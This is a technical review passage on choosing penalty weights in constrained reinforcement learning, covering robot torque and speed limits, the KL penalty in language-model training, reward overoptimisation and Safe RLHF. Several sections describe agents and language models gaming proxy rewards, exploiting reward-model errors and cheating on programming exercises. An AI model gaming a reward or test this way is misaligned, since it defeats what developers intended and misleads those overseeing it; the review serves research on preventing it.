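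An earlier sweep used six simulated robots from a standard test suite. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) set a limit of 25% on average torque, the turning force that the robots' motors apply, to make the motors last longer. They trained each robot for a million steps with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table leaves out 0.00001, which didn't keep any robot within the limit. Each cell gives the torque, with the return in brackets.

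| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 2.4% (12) |
| Walker | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 17.8% (266) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2,611) | 15.7% (866) | 14.3% (329) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1,152) | 30.5% (119) |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 13.9% (−2.4) |
| Ant | 36.7% (1,313) | 16.6% (1,012) | 16.7% (957) |

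With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ant and the half-cheetah met the limit, but the swimmer and the humanoid exceeded it. The ant kept 77% of its unpenalised return, while the half-cheetah earned no return.

Tessler and colleagues' own figures don't support their suggestion that robots with higher returns need larger penalty weights. A weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer, which had by far the lowest unpenalised return, but large enough to stop the half-cheetah, which had one of the highest, from learning its task. This fits the argument that the required weight depends on the exchange rate and not on the size of the return.

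Some of the results must come from imperfect training. Suppose that policy 1 has the highest score at a weight λ₁ and policy 2 has the highest score at a larger weight λ₂. Writing R for return and C for cost, this means that

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot be larger than C₁, which means that a larger weight never raises the cost of the best policy. But the humanoid used more torque with a weight of 100 than with no penalty, and it earned a higher return with a weight of 0.1 than with none. A million steps were probably too few for it to learn the task properly. In the Doom sweep, however, the cost falls in every task each time the weight goes up.

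The sweep is also coarse, with a 10,000-fold gap between 0.00001 and 0.1, so a weight that suits the half-cheetah may lie in between. An automatically adjusted weight gave that robot a return of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly above the limit.

The 2017 comparison on a four-legged robot belongs with these sweeps. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. A weight of 1 led to massive violations, and a weight of 5 prevented learning. The result is harder to interpret because the weight multiplied the sum of the cost and an estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe area. The program updated the model behind this estimate at every iteration, so the penalty for the same behavior could change during the run, even though the weight was fixed.

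### A penalty that tolerates a wide range of weights

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence in favour of fixed weights, although it begins by criticising them. The researchers first varied the strength of an ordinary penalty in a task where a cart balances a pole. The cart earned 1 for each step with the pole upright and received a penalty of 1, before weighting, whenever the pole leaned or swung too far. The researchers present the results as an example of how awkward such penalties are to tune, which is again evidence that performance is sensitive to the weight.

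They then used a fixed weight of 5 in their own method, across six tasks that included robot control and simulated driving. Their penalty has a different form. The agent minimises

−Q(s, a) + κ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ),

where Q is the predicted future return from taking action a in situation s, Q_c is the predicted future cost, δ is the limit on that cost and κ is the weight. The agent pays only for the part of the predicted cost that exceeds the limit. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one has no effect once the predicted cost is below δ, so a very large κ does not change the best policy.

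According to a theorem that Zhang and colleagues use, the penalty gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest weight needed in any situation. That weight is hard to compute for a real task, but in their experiments with a running robot and simulated driving, learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of κ. When κ was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle at an acceptable level.

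The penalty alone does not explain these results, because the method also adjusts each proposed action to reduce its predicted cost before the agent carries it out. The researchers tested the two parts separately on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. With neither part, the robot exceeded the limit in 95% of time steps. The penalty alone reduced this to 5%, the adjustments alone to 39%, and the two together to 0.6%. The return fell from 1,382 without any restriction to 1,016 with the penalty alone and 966 with both parts.

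These results are also relevant to drift, because a fixed weight kept the robot mostly within the speed limit at the end of training, after it had learnt to run. With this kind of penalty, a designer can set the weight well above the current exchange rate, leaving room for the rate to grow, without making the best policy more cautious than the limit requires. The researchers did not measure the exchange rate, so the room left by a weight of 5 is unknown.

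In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) placed a safety filter between a learning program and a drone. The filter uses a model of the drone to replace any action that would break a constraint, and the program receives a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. If the penalty weight is too small, the program may keep proposing unsafe actions, but the filter stops them as long as its model is accurate enough. The risk is instead that the program comes to depend on the filter and performs badly without it.

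### Evidence from within a training run

A penalty weight fixed at zero can look adequate early in training and fail later. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with no penalty on the half-cheetah, with a cost for speed and a limit of 152. After 100,000 steps its average cost was 97.6, and it had not exceeded the limit in any episode. The researchers explain that this was only because it had not yet learnt to run. After a million steps its average cost was 296.9, and it had exceeded the limit in 378 episodes. Its return had risen from 670 to 2,791.

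A designer who had stopped checking at 100,000 steps would have concluded that the robot needed no penalty. The robot earned reward for running forward, so going faster increased its reward from the first step, and with a penalty weight of zero, nothing offset the gain. The robot took a long time to become fast enough to break the limit, so the late violations don't show that the exchange rate rose.

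Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with an adaptive multiplier, and its safety cost spiked when it learnt to run. This robot is a better candidate for a rising exchange rate, because a robot that can run gains much more by leaving the safe area than one that can barely walk.

The researchers also considered starting with a very large weight and letting the automatic rule reduce it. In two tasks with a simpler robot, a starting weight of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. They argue that the weight might already have fallen by the time the robot discovers an unsafe behaviour that earns more reward. This is a plausible account of drift, but they did not measure the exchange rate before and after the robot learnt to run, and the weight in that experiment was not fixed.

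Tessler and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. Because returns grow during training, a penalty that suits a skilled agent may overwhelm the small rewards of an agent early in training, which then learns only to satisfy the constraint. The agents that stopped collecting items in Remedy Rush behaved roughly this way. If both arguments are right, a task may have no fixed weight that is small enough at the start of training and large enough at the end. Tessler and colleagues use their argument to support adjusting the weight, but they report no experiment comparing the weights needed at different times.

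Ma and colleagues state most directly that different stages of training may call for penalties of different sizes, but they use a different kind of penalty. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the cost of its plans. Because the model can be wrong, the agent adds a safety margin of κ times the model's uncertainty to each predicted cost, and the total has to stay within the limit. The number κ therefore controls how cautious the agent is about errors in its model, not how much reward offsets a unit of cost.

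One experiment compared fixed and adjustable values of the margin κ in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with 30 rounds of training in each. With κ fixed at 0, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the cost limit. The average was 0.7 with κ fixed at 0.1 and zero with κ adjusted automatically. The adjusted κ tended to fall during training, so the agent needed less of a margin over time. A task penalty that becomes too small would need to increase instead.

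Ma and colleagues attribute the failures of the fixed values mainly to differences between the grid worlds, since a margin too small for one world was too large for another. In their two larger tasks, a fixed value was sometimes safer than the adjusted one. With κ fixed at 1, the half-cheetah never exceeded its speed limit during training, whereas with the adjusted κ it averaged 1.7 episodes over the limit out of every 100. In a car-racing task with a limit of zero skids, there were 30 episodes with violations under the fixed value and 93 under the adjusted value. Returns were higher with the adjusted value in both tasks, by about a third for the half-cheetah and 3.5 times as high for the car.

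### Misweighted rewards and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues varied how capable agents were by changing the size of the network, the precision with which the agent could choose its actions, the amount of noise in its observations and the length of training. They gave the agents a proxy reward to maximise and judged them by a true reward that represented what the designer wanted. A misweighted proxy has the right terms but gives one of them the wrong weight.

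More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply at a certain level of capability, as the agent switched to qualitatively different behaviour. Pan and colleagues point out that these thresholds make safety hard to monitor, because the behaviour of weaker agents gives little warning of them. They proposed developing detectors for abnormal policies and tested several simple ones.

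The exchange rate explains when a misweighted penalty should produce this pattern. Suppose that the proxy has a penalty weight λ, that the true reward has a larger weight λ_true, and that the agent discovers a behaviour that adds ΔR to its return and ΔC to its cost. The proxy reward changes by ΔR − λΔC and the true reward by ΔR − λ_trueΔC. The first rises while the second falls if

λ < ΔR/ΔC < λ_true.

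If the exchange rate ΔR/ΔC is above λ_true, the proxy and true rewards both rise, even though the cost rises too. For example, with λ = 1 and λ_true = 3, a behaviour that adds 20 to the return and 10 to the cost raises the proxy reward by 10 but lowers the true reward by 10. A behaviour that adds 40 to the return and 10 to the cost raises both rewards.

This may partly explain why larger networks earned less true reward in only one of the four misweighted tasks. In the other three, the agents may not have found a behaviour whose exchange rate fell between the two weights. It also means that a stable true reward doesn't prove that the cost is under control, so a designer with a strict limit has to check the cost directly.

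Most of these experiments compare separately trained agents, so they show what a more capable agent does when the weight is too small. They don't show whether a weight that was once large enough becomes too small as a single agent improves. The experiments on training length come closer to testing this. In Riverraid, true reward fell late in training, as one would expect from drift, but the researchers had deliberately set the weight too low, so the exchange rate may have exceeded it from the start.

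More recent work on robots and games has added little on this point. The 2025 Doom sweep and the 2025 sweep by Spoor and colleagues compare weights across tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* and *Countdown-Code*, both from 2026, follow a single run and find a late change, but they study language models that cheat on programming exercises and do not vary or measure a penalty weight. The main evidence against drift is still from Zhang and colleagues, whose fixed weight worked throughout a run in several tasks, though with the help of a correction step.

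### The experiment that would settle the matter

To isolate drift, researchers would need to train an agent with one fixed weight, save checkpoints throughout the run and measure the exchange rate at each one. The reward and cost formulas would have to stay the same, with no normalisation and no learned estimate in the cost, because a change of scale could otherwise be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

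The researchers should measure the exchange rate at the cost limit rather than around the agent's current policy. There, the rate tends to equal the weight once training settles, however much the agent has learnt. From each checkpoint, they could start a small sweep of short runs, with some weights well below the original and some well above it, and take the slope of the resulting curve at the limit.

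If the slope starts below the fixed weight and passes it before the cost exceeds the limit, the penalty was large enough at first but became too small as the agent improved. If the slope is above the weight from the first checkpoint, the weight was always too small and the agent just took time to learn to exploit this, as with the unpenalised half-cheetah. If the cost exceeds the limit while the slope stays below the weight, the likely cause is a fault in training, such as poor predictions of future cost.

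The short runs should all have the same length, because a longer one would give the agent time to discover new behaviour and would measure the skills of a later stage. They would also need many repetitions, because results differ so much between runs with the same weight. Eight checkpoints, five weights and ten repetitions would require 400 short runs in addition to the ten original ones. This is practical in a fast simulator. A full run of 500 million steps in the Doom benchmark takes about two hours on a machine with one graphics processor, so 400 runs of a tenth of that length would take about 80 hours.

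None of the studies described here did this, and no one appears to have published such an experiment for simulated robots or games. Achiam and colleagues tracked the cost through a run but let the weight change. Pan and colleagues kept the weight fixed but did not measure the exchange rate.

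## The KL penalty in language-model training

The robot penalties in the previous section applied to torque, speed or collisions. The best-known fixed penalty in language-model training, the KL penalty, applies to how far the model has moved from the one that training started with. Developers write its weight as β. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, so one can calculate how a larger reward changes the effect of a fixed β instead of inferring it from sweeps.

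### What the penalty charges for

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its token probabilities together give each complete answer y to a prompt a probability π(y). Before reinforcement learning begins, developers freeze a copy of the model as the reference model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

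where the sum runs over all answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Training maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and E_π is the average over the trained model's answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which charges β times the difference in log-probability at every token and adds the score at the end of the answer.

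Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty when training a version of GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style. They wanted the penalty to keep the answers varied and keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story tasks, the penalty also partly defined the task, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence. Without it, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

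### The best policy, and what scale does to it

Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If one substitutes this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

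E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Because π* changes smoothly with β, the optimum does not switch suddenly as it did in the earlier car example.

The formula depends on the reward r and the weight β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this to replace the two settings with their ratio.

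Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and all other answers share the same lower reward. The table shows the best policy for several values of the first answer's reward advantage.

| Reward advantage | Probability of the answer | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 4.3 |

An advantage of A multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(A/β). When β is 1, an advantage of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7, and an advantage of 6 by about 400. If the rewards triple and β stays at 1, an answer that started at 1% goes from about 7% to about 80%. Raising β to 3 would bring it back to 7%.

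The penalty for moving towards one answer also has a maximum. A model that always gave this answer would have a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and so a penalty of 4.6β. Once the advantage passes about 4.6β, the best policy gives the answer more than half the time.

### Rising scores and changing scales

If a developer trains one reward model and then leaves it unchanged, r, β and π_ref stay constant, so the formula fixes the best policy before training begins. The average score still rises during training as the model improves or learns to exploit the reward model's errors, but this rise does not weaken β. If the model discovers an exploitable error late in training, the error was there from the first step and β was already too small to keep the model from exploiting it. Similarly, the half-cheetah's weight of zero was already too small before it had learnt to run.

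Retraining the reward model between rounds can weaken the KL penalty even if β stays the same. The gaps between scores reflect the reward model's confidence, so a new version trained on more or cleaner comparisons may rank answers in the same order with wider gaps. If the gaps triple, the penalty is one third as strong relative to the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues met this problem when they retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. To keep its scale consistent, they rescaled its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. This removes any overall change of scale, but the scores of rare answers can still change, and training pushes the model toward those answers. With the variance fixed at 1, a 1-in-100 answer can score 2 points above the average of the others, or 6 points above, since even the larger gap contributes only 0.36 to the variance.

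At every step, the standard version of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt, but it does not rescale the KL term. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right and about 0.1 when 1% or 99% are. Compared with training on unscaled rewards, a fixed β therefore acts like β/2 on prompts with a 50% success rate and like about β/10 on prompts with a 1% or 99% success rate.

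*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found similar evidence in an experiment with small models. It measured how many groups containing a success a model needed to learn with a KL penalty of β = 1, with division by the group's standard deviation, with both, and with neither. The model needed about as many of these groups with both as with neither, as one would expect if the division enlarges the reward and so offsets part of the penalty.

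### Weights that follow a target distance

Automatic adjustment of β predates its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, a method that improves a policy in small steps, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their KL penalty limited the distance between the policies before and after each update, rather than the distance from a fixed reference model. They argued that a single β is hard to choose even for one problem, because the problem's characteristics change as the agent learns. Their rule therefore measures the KL after each update, then doubles β if the KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β if the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5.

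The results gave this argument little support. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best adaptive setting averaged 0.74 and the best fixed weight 0.72. Fixed weights of 1, 3 and 10 all fell between 0.69 and 0.72. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, averaged 0.82 and became the method's standard form.

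Ziegler and colleagues turned to an adaptive β for a practical reason. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Their rule, applied to the distance from the frozen reference, is

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and then β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

Each update changes β by at most 2%. The KL target was 10 nats for cheerful stories and 6 for descriptive ones. For summaries, β stayed fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

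A target in nats does not depend on the scale of the reward. If retraining triples the scores, the rule will eventually triple β and return the model to the same distance. At 2% per update, however, this takes at least 56 updates, and the penalty is too weak until then.

Such rules can also let the penalty grow too large. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under PPO with an adaptive β, initially 0.05, began to fall partway through training. The researchers attribute this to the model drifting so far from the reference that the KL term came to dominate the reward.

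Adaptive weights remain in use. *PowerGenie* (2026), a paper on power converter design, multiplies β by an exponential function of the gap between measured and target KL, within fixed bounds. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adjusts β to hold the KL near 0.15, because the same β had produced different KL values in models of different sizes. For one model, the adjusted β had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, which may be partly due to the controller overshooting. The study's main findings also held with a fixed β.

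### Does the penalty prevent overoptimisation?

Since the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, a model that scores ever higher on it may at some point get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and from these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. With d standing for the square root of the KL from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

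d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. If the formula holds far enough out, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score at a given KL distance was the same whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. A larger β only made the run settle at a smaller distance, an effect they compare to stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other experiments with β at zero.

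Stopping early can still help considerably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were poor with a β of 0 and with a β of 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which significantly reduced performance. With five reward models, and a reward equal to either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. Much of the benefit of a large β may therefore come from compensating for an unreliable reward model.

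The distance a model can safely travel should then depend on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two numbers, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The budget should therefore grow with that logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats. Their formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A developer who collects more data and retrains the reward model thus has two reasons to revisit β: the scores have a new scale, and they can be trusted over a new distance.

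### When no weight is large enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a case in which the penalty fails at every β. They treat the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and examine how often the reference model's answers have very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

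Suppose that before training, the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and that the trained model gives such answers with probability 10/t. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. With t = 1,000, these answers go from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the KL is 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the KL is only 0.00015 nats. A large enough t therefore makes the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for this gain in reward or any larger one. Nearly all the model's answers are the same as before training, so it is no more useful.

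If the probability that the error exceeds t is exp(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t is, so the penalty coefficient β can limit it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can make the model as useful as one wants.

The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. "Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and their scores looked light-tailed. It also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by roughly 0.02 points. But the paper doubts that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, and it expects that future reward models may have heavier tails. It also notes that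 policies that gain reward without becoming more useful are only one family among the high-scoring ones, so training might not find them. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but the paper argues that an adaptive β with a KL target does not, because the model can make its exploits more extreme without increasing its KL divergence.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

In 2025 many developers stopped using the KL penalty for models that reason at length before answering, following the example of *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, which removes one of the reasons for staying close to the reference model. The recipe raised accuracy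 on a competition test from 30% to 50%. Based on a step-by-step comparison, *DAPO* attributes the gain to changes in clipping, sampling, loss calculation and the treatment of overlong answers. The comparison doesn't test the removal of the KL penalty separately, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

Later recipes also dropped the KL penalty, often without testing the change again. *UloRL* (2025) and *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) both drop it and cite DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because a reference model would not fit in the memory of the two available GPUs. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that other methods from the same period kept the penalty, including REINFORCE++ and the method used to train the Kimi models.

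Some developers keep the penalty only where they think it helps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in stages, using a KL penalty in the first stage to stabilise training. They then retrained the original model on shortened versions of its best answers and left the penalty out of the next stage, reasoning that it would restrict exploration from an already good starting point.

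A third group resets the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the penalty to keep training stable and the answers varied, but reports that the KL term came to dominate training as the model moved away from the reference, until the model hardly changed. It therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model. Here the fixed weight became too large for the task, the reverse of the problem with the car.

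Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty more than the value of β suggests. If each round reaches its best policy, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and m rounds give the same result as a single round with β/m. With a β of 1, the answer with a reward advantage of 2 goes from a probability of 1% to 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. The KL from the current reference is 0.08, 0.34 and 0.42 nats in the three rounds, but the KL from the original model reaches 3.2 nats by the end. A developer who resets the reference should keep measuring the distance from the original model.

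Resets may still be better than lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that divides β by the round number, which in theory has the same best policy. The schedule improved on a fixed β but did not match the resets. The researchers attribute this to each new reference keeping the model near a region where the reward model had proved good in the previous round.

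Few experiments have directly tested removing the KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. However, the models were trained from scratch and the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty tied to an original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a theoretical point about that kind of penalty. When β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the loss of earlier abilities.

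Even when a published β is above zero, the penalty may not work as the formula describes. Software estimates the KL from sampled answers, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that some common ways of doing so give the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], works if the program subtracts it from the reward. If the program puts it directly into the loss, its gradient does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero, so the run has added noise but no KL penalty. The estimate that GRPO uses is also biased, and DeepSeek-V3.2 includes a correction for it.

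### Is it a safety term?

The penalty depends on how rare an answer is under the reference model, not on how harmful it is. The maximum penalty for a harmful answer that the reference gives 1% of the time is 4.6β, a third of the maximum for a harmless answer that it gives once in a million times. Under Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats, a model could always give an answer that the reference gives once in 22,000 attempts. Gao and colleagues likewise note that small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

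A programming error in Ziegler and colleagues' project showed that a language model can stay close to natural language without staying safe. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest human ratings while keeping its text fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

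Raising β can make a model less safe. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model scores refusal 2 points higher. The best policy refuses 86% of the time with a β of 0.5, but only 45% of the time with a β of 1. By the inequality in the previous section, a larger λ on a true safety cost never raises the cost of the best policy. A larger β can raise it, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model even where the reference model is unsafe.

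The penalty is easier to defend as an indirect safeguard that keeps the model where the reward model can still identify bad answers. Distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to where that is. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, divided answers into two groups: those containing only tokens supported by the reward model's training data, and those with at least one unsupported token. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 76% of comparisons within the first group and 58% within the second, where guessing would give 50%. They propose penalising only the unsupported tokens, so that the model can change freely where the scores are reliable.

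If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, a penalty with weight β guarantees that the best policy raises the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of exp(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 1, a harmful type of answer that starts at 1% stays below 3%. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a β of 1 as far above common values such as 0.04, and at 0.04 the factor is about 70 billion. At such common weights, any limit on harm has to come from a separate measure of it, such as the score of a model trained to recognise harmful answers.

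## Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness with a fixed weight

A penalty for harmful answers requires a score for harm, just as the robots' penalties required a count of collisions. No simulator can count harmful answers, so developers train a network on human judgements to score answers for harm. This score has no natural unit, so the weight that multiplies it is harder to choose than a penalty per collision.

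### One preference or two

The simplest approach is to ask annotators which of two answers is better overall and train a single reward model on their choices. Each annotator decides how much helpfulness makes up for how much harm, and the reward model learns a rough average of those decisions. Because there is no explicit penalty weight to raise, a developer who later wants a safer model has to collect new judgements.

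The alternative is to train one network on judgements of helpfulness and another, the cost model, on judgements of harm. If r(y) and c(y) are their scores for an answer y, the language model trains on r(y) − λc(y), usually with a KL penalty.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they ranked the two separately, and 61.7% of the time when they gave an overall preference. A language model trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on the separate rankings. The second model also had an adaptive multiplier, so the annotation method may not explain the whole difference.

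### What a point of score is worth

A reward model learns only the differences between scores, and a gap of g corresponds to predicted odds of exp(g) to 1 that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to a preference of 75%, a gap of 2.2 to 90% and a gap of 4.6 to 99%. The scale therefore measures how consistently annotators choose, not how much good or harm an answer does. An insult that every annotator notices can produce a larger gap in cost than a wrong drug dose that a third of them overlook.

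The penalty weight converts between two such scales. Suppose that 90% of annotators find answer A more helpful than answer B, and 75% find it more harmful. If both networks fit these judgements exactly, A scores 2.2 higher on helpfulness and 1.1 higher on harmfulness, so the weight must exceed 2 for B to score higher overall. If clearer instructions raised agreement about harm to 90%, the harmfulness gap would grow to 2.2 and any weight above 1 would be enough, although A would be no more harmful than before. If agreement about helpfulness rose to 99% instead, the required weight would go from 2 to about 4.2, so better helpfulness data can make a fixed weight insufficient.

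Training settings also change the scale of the scores. From the second of their three rounds, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the squared scores, which pulls them towards zero. A weight chosen for the first round's networks would therefore have had a different effect in the second.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the harm score. This doesn't matter when harm is penalized with a fixed weight, but a limit on harm has to be measured from a known zero point. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore uses comparisons to estimate which changes to the model would reduce harm, and absolute safety judgements to estimate how far the model is from the limit.

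### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues obtained a zero point by collecting a safety label for each answer in addition to the rankings. Annotators checked the answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The cost model then minimised

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(y₂)),

where y₁ is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, y₂ is the other answer, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so zero marks the safety boundary.

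Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A low average can still include bad answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The multiplier λ adjusted automatically, but they still had to choose the limit by hand, on the cost model's own scale.

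They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, had them annotated, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that made the latest model misbehave and added them to the training set.

Human evaluators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the answers from the model after round three. Helpfulness also improved. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the adaptive multiplier, because each round also used new prompts and newly trained scoring networks.

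### Seven fixed weights against an adaptive one

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on r(y) − λc(y) with the weight λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model with the adaptive multiplier did better than both.

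No fixed weight in the test matched the adaptive one, but an untested value might have. When training includes a KL penalty, each weight has exactly one best policy, so if the multiplier settles at some value, a run that uses this value from the start has the same best policy as the adaptive run. Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier during the first round, but they did not report a run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value. Such a run would have shown whether the multiplier found a better weight than the seven they tried or whether changing the weight during training helped in itself.

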